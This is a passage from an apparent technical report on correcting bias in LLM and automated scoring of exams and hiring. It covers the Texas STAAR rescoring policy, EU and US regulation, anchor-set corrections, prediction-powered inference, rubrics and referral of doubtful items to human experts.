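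Reviewing scores on only one side of the cutoff can change the overall results. Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has had essays rescored automatically when a student is within one point of the next performance level. Northside, a large San Antonio district, says this affected 23% of its reading tests in grades 3 to 8. Suppose 1,000 students are one point short of passing and another 1,000 have just passed, and a second reading would move a fifth of each group up and a fifth down. Rereading only the first group gives 200 more students a pass, while the 200 in the second group who would have dropped below the cutoff keep theirs. The pass rate rises even if the first scores were unbiased. The policy is defensible, since wrongly failing a student probably does more harm than wrongly passing one, but the extra passes aren't evidence that the engine scored too harshly. The policy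 can also miss the largest errors, because a third-grader who unfairly lost 4 points may be well below the range that triggers rescoring.

Those students can still appeal, if someone is willing to risk $50. The principal of Thomas Jefferson, where most families have low incomes, doubted that parents would take that risk, and his district paid instead. Across Texas, about 51,000 requests in 2026 didn't raise a score. At $50 each, the fees for those requests would total about $2.6 million.

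### Rules for exams and hiring

The Texas Education Agency now provides automatic hand rescoring of certain reading tests by choice. House Bill 8 will require it from the 2027–28 school year, according to the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. That year the law also replaces STAAR with three shorter tests whose questions will adapt to each student's earlier answers, so the agency will need new evidence about the scoring engine.

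The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. It treats systems as high-risk if they evaluate students' learning, decide on admissions, filter job applications or assess candidates, with some exceptions for minor tasks. Makers of these systems must manage risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical records and state how accurate the systems are. The systems must also allow for effective human oversight, and the Act mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, a tendency Lane and colleagues observed.

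These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for exams and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions with serious effects that a machine makes alone. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it. If an organisation has employees approve each score but they mostly go along with the rater, the law may therefore still treat the score as the decision.

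American rules on hiring mostly target discrimination. Since October 2025, California regulations have applied existing discrimination law to automated tools used in employment decisions and required employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Since 2023, New York City has required an independent bias audit of an automated hiring tool within the year before an employer uses it. The auditor calculates how often members of each sex and ethnic group are selected, or score above the median, and divides that rate by the rate for the most successful group.

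An audit like this could have detected a rater that marked one ethnic group down by 5 points, but not one that marked everybody down by 5 points, because the groups' rates would fall equally and their ratio would stay at 1. It also can't show whether a difference between groups comes from the rater or from the applicants' qualifications, since nobody has to compare the scores with an expert's.

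## Tests of ways to correct the bias

An organisation can correct a uniform bias by measuring it on an anchor set of items that experts have also scored. The simplest method subtracts the average bias on the anchor set from every new score. Another fits a straight line that predicts the expert score from the automated one. Percentile matching replaces each automated score with the expert score at the same percentile.

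If a rater scores everything exactly 10 points too low, subtracting its offset of −10 corrects the scores completely. Subtracting the offset doesn't help when a rater compresses scores around the experts' average, because that rater's offset is zero. A linear correction can spread those scores out again. Real automated scores also contain errors that vary from item to item, which these methods cannot remove.

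### Results on the Brazilian essays

Sunkavalli tried all three methods on the Brazilian essays, measuring the bias on one set of essays and the remaining error on 400 others. He added this test after registering his plans, so it is exploratory. The table shows his results with 100 anchor essays. The last two columns are for Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the most severe judges, with a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000.

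| Correction | Typical error, averaged over judges | Essays Nova Lite wrongly fails | Essays Nova Lite wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Line | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Percentile matching | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Subtracting Nova Lite's offset raises every score by about 148 points, so most of the essays it wrongly failed now pass, but so do some weak ones. Its wrong decisions fall from 57% to 26% of all essays. Sunkavalli concludes that none of his judges should make pass-or-fail decisions alone, even after correction.

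Giving every essay the average human mark would have produced a typical error of about 180 points, the standard deviation of the human marks, and the uncorrected judges' typical error was larger.

Percentile matching would have done almost as badly with unlimited anchors. It gives the corrected scores the same spread as the human marks, and two sets of marks with that spread and a correlation of .52 typically differ by 180 × √(2 × (1 − .52)), or about 176 points. The best line has a smaller error, 180 × √(1 − .52²), or about 154 points, because it pulls scores towards the average. Overfitting, which here means copying chance features of the anchor set, therefore explains little of percentile matching's poor result, although Sunkavalli thinks it was the cause.

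The correction with the smallest error leaves the scores varying only about half as much as the human marks. Percentile matching removes this compression, but it makes larger errors on individual essays. It still gets the overall pass rate right because Nova Lite's wrongful passes and fails cancel out.

### How many anchors are enough

With a mean offset, Sunkavalli's typical error was 167 points with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. An offset estimated from 10 anchors could easily be wrong by 50 points (160 / √10), while one estimated from 100 is typically wrong by about 16. A 50-point error in the offset barely changes the typical error, because the error on a single essay is already large, but it moves every student's mark in the same direction.

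*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that fitting a line was unreliable with fewer than about 40 anchors. A line needs more data than an offset because it has two numbers to estimate instead of one, and more flexible methods need even more. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a linear correction with a neural network that can reshape the whole distribution of scores. The linear correction did better overall with 100 anchors, and the network did better with 1,500.

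Organisations can reuse one set of anchors to correct different judges. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) provides 32 conversations for every new judge to score, and a method for adjusting the judge's average and spread to match the human ones. Those conversations were chosen because they worked well for the judges available at the time, so they may work less well for a very different model. The anchors must also resemble the items being scored, because a judge's severity can change with the exam and the rubric.

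### Repeated scoring and new versions

Scoring each item several times can't replace an anchor set. On the Brazilian essays, a judge's repeated scores for the same essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points. Averaging three scores reduces this to 25, and averaging 100 to about 4. But averaging doesn't change an offset such as Claude Sonnet 4.6's 189 points.

Much of the variation between repeated scores came from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Setting it to zero made scores more consistent but changed no judge's average by more than 9 points.

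An organisation can check whether a new version of a judge needs a new correction by having the old and new versions score the same anchor essays and testing whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. Because both versions score the same essays, differences in essay quality cancel out. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of his five version changes at least 86% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point drop between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, took about 100 essays.

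This check requires the old version's scores but no expert marks, so an organisation should store those scores in case the provider withdraws the model. Monitoring QWK instead would have detected the 133-point drop between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 only 77% of the time with 20 essays, and wouldn't have shown whether scores had risen or fallen. When Sunkavalli measured each version's offset separately on 100 anchors, the spurious drop shrank to 0.1 points on average, though a single correction would usually be within 13 points of the right one.

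### Correcting an average

Sometimes an organisation only needs an average, such as the mean score in a national exam. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science*, combines automated scores for every item with expert scores for a few:

corrected mean = automated mean over all items + average of (expert score − automated score) on the anchor set

Suppose an automated rater gives 10,000 items a mean score of 68. On 200 randomly chosen anchors, the experts' scores average 6 points lower than the automated rater's, and the differences have a standard deviation of 10. The corrected mean is 68 − 6 = 62. If the automated scores have a standard deviation of 15, the standard error of the corrected mean is √(10²/200 + 15²/10,000), or about 0.7, so the experts' mean for all 10,000 items is probably between 60.6 and 63.4.

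*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that, for yes-or-no judgements, this estimate is unbiased at any sample size. It stays unbiased even if the automated rater is severe, compresses its scores or favours long answers, as long as the anchors are a random sample of the items. If an exam board picks anchors that are easy to mark, the correction will be wrong for the other items.

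The automated scores save expert time only if they correlate with the experts' scores. In the example, the expert scores have a standard deviation of about 18 if the differences don't depend on the automated score. The board would then need about 620 expert scores to estimate the mean equally well without the automated rater. The saving is much smaller for Sunkavalli's judges. Their correlation is .52, so even with unlimited automated marks, 100 human marks estimate the mean only about as well as 137 human marks alone.

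Even that figure assumes the method gives the automated scores the best possible weight. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a refinement that estimates this weight from the data and sets it close to zero if the automated scores add nothing. The paper also cites evidence that prediction-powered inference can do worse than using the expert scores alone when there are very few of them, and its software requires at least 15.

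Subtracting 6 from every item's score would correct the average but still leave a typical error of 10 points in individual scores. An item with a corrected score of 64 would have about a one in three chance of an expert score below 60. Correcting the average for one school also requires anchors from that school, unless the rater is equally severe at every school.

### Correcting for features of the item

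Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, presented a method called Bridge at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. It assumes that people's ratings come from an underlying score, which cutoffs turn into ratings such as 3 or 4. The judge has its own underlying score:

judge's score = *β* × people's score + *γ* × feature

The feature could be an answer's length or its amount of bold text, and the model can include many features at once. If *β* is 1 and *γ* is −0.5 for each standard deviation of length, the judge's score for an answer two standard deviations longer than average is 1 unit lower than the score people would give, and Bridge adds that unit back.

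To fit the model, Maia Polo and colleagues estimated how likely the judge was to give each possible rating, either from the judge's own probabilities or by asking it 50 times. They converted these probabilities into the judge's underlying score, then found the values of *β*, *γ* and the cutoffs that best predicted the human ratings.

Tests of Bridge, a correction method, covered six automated judges, including GPT-4.1 and several small models. They used about 2,800 rated answers and 5,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two chatbot replies. With 20 to 320 human ratings, Bridge made the judges' predictions more accurate and their probabilities more realistic, even without any features. Adding features sometimes helped, but most of the improvement came from adjusting the scale.

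The features are more useful for showing where judges and people differ. All six judges valued long answers less than people did. On Chatbot Arena, they also valued creativity less and bold text more. In the OPRAISE test, by contrast, LLM marks rose with essay length, while human marks hardly did. The people in the Bridge study weren't examiners and may have liked long answers more than examiners do.

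Bridge may also exaggerate these gaps, because it assumes that a judge's score depends only on people's score and the listed features. Suppose a judge favors long answers exactly as much as people do but makes random mistakes about individual answers. Its score then predicts people's opinions imperfectly, and length supplies some of the missing information, so the fitted *γ* for length is negative even though the judge isn't biased against length. The estimated gap on Chatbot Arena was −2.05 for the small GPT-4.1-nano and −0.54 for GPT-4.1, which is consistent with less accurate judges producing larger false gaps. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that their estimates describe associations, not causes, and can mislead if the model leaves out important features.

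*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects a judge's stated confidence for groups of items, such as answers from models related to the judge. This can remove biases that cancel out in the overall offset, but only for groups whose errors appear in the data it uses.

No adjustment to the automated scores can make up for facts that experts know but an item's file leaves out. In the basic model, the rater scores thinly documented items with a quality of 80 about 16 points lower than the experts do. An anchor set would show no bias to correct, because the rater offsets these errors by overrating other items whose files look the same.

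### Expert-written rubrics

Experts can put some of their knowledge into a rubric. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write short checklists for requests to a chatbot, including requirements that the request only implied, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for the elderly. Judges then chose between two answers to each request. Judges without a rubric were right 40% to 47% of the time, and systems that wrote their own rubrics were right about 58% of the time. Using the human-written rubrics added another 27 percentage points.

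That gap is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. But *RubricRAG* (2026) also found that model-written rubrics are poor substitutes for human-written ones. Scores based on the two kinds of rubric had rank correlations of only .33 to .55.

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed experts about what makes a good source for an AI-written answer about the news, and turned their reasoning into rules. The scores from a judge using these rules differed from the experts' overall scores by an average of 12.8 points out of 100, compared with 27.6 and 28.9 for two AI systems that devised their own rubrics.

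The comparison doesn't show how much the experts' rules helped, because the developers had also tuned the guided judge on about 230 sources labelled by experts, while the other systems saw no labels and used a different scale. A simple anchor-set correction might have removed some of the other systems' error. Even with this tuning, the guided judge's rank correlation with the experts' overall scores was only .37, compared with .14 and .16 for the other systems. Several of the researchers work for Forum AI, which builds such judges.

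LLM judges can apply some expert rubrics about as consistently as experts do. In *PRBench* (2025), judges and experts decided which criteria answers to professional questions met. Two of the three judges had a kappa of about .60 with the experts, compared with .59 between experts. But a rubric doesn't necessarily stop judges from being more severe than experts. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), judges agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' decisions that a criterion wasn't met, but were much more likely than the experts to reject a criterion. The paper suggests that the judges gave less credit for partly meeting a criterion. An organisation may therefore need an anchor set as well as a good rubric.

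Making a rubric more detailed doesn't always help. *CQA-Eval* (2025) found that detailed instructions sometimes brought GPT-4o's ratings of the correctness of clinical answers closer to experts' ratings, but simpler instructions worked better for relevance.

One way to try to improve a rubric is to rewrite the parts that LLM judges disagree about, which requires no expert marks. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges on three sets of texts. On news summaries, the rewriting raised the judges' agreement with each other by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their agreement with experts changed by −0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

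*SoK* (2026), a review of automated grading in law, suggests that persuasiveness and the weighing of arguments may be hard to capture in rubric criteria written in advance. Lawyers may find it easier to say which of two briefs is more persuasive than to list what makes it so. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected both rubric scores and such comparisons from practising lawyers, so researchers can test whether comparisons preserve more of the lawyers' expertise than scores do. The lawyers' time was worth about $48,500.

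### Reference answers and local notes

A reference answer gives a judge missing facts about the task, but it doesn't show how much credit a good answer of a different kind deserves.

Local notes supply missing facts about the item. In the basic model, a note containing everything the expert knew would raise the score of the excellent but thinly documented item from 57.5 to 73, the expert's score. A vaguer note, with three times the noise variance, would raise the score to 67.

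Notes omit whatever their writers didn't think to include, and they can pass on an expert's prejudice along with her knowledge. They may also create a new bias between groups if well-connected applicants are more likely to have someone write a note for them. To test whether notes help, researchers could score the same items with and without them. The experts who provide the reference scores shouldn't also write the notes, because the notes may then improve agreement simply by revealing what those experts think.

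Examples of experts' reasoning may also help, but the results are mixed. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* found that showing a judge human-rated examples worked better than rescaling its scores, while Maia Polo and colleagues found that examples worked poorly compared with their own method. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, most judges reached only fair agreement with the expert even when given polished versions of her comments on other cases.

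### Sending items to experts

The most direct remedy is to have experts rate the items the automated rater is most likely to get wrong. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) proposes sending human markers the essays that fall near a grade boundary or on which raters disagree. *CHiL(L)Grader* (2026) sends them the answers that a model grades with low confidence, then trains the model further on their corrections.

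Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 60, and the corrected automated scores average 62, with a standard deviation of 15 and a typical error of 10. About 19% of pass-or-fail decisions would differ from the experts'. Sending experts every script within 5 points of the pass mark, about a quarter of the total, would reduce this to about 8%, all on scripts that nobody rereads.

An organisation should refer thinly documented items over a wider range of scores around the pass mark than well-documented items. In the basic model, an item that scores 52.5 has about a 6% chance of really being worth 60 or more if it is well documented, and a 28% chance if it is thinly documented.

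A rater's confidence can help identify items it may have scored wrongly, but only if that confidence matches its accuracy. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) explains that a grader that reports 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier system that used answers people had already marked to set a confidence threshold that would keep errors below a chosen limit. In Texas, the engine's errors were larger on the answers it was least confident about. But a judge that gives the same wrong score every time will look confident if the organisation measures confidence by consistency.

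Referral also depends on what the expert knows. An expert who doesn't know the applicant or the programme may read a thin file better than the automated rater, but she can't supply the missing facts. Items that lack those facts should go to someone who knows the applicant or the programme, or who can ask for more evidence. If that person is prejudiced or mistaken, referral will replace the automated rater's error with her own.
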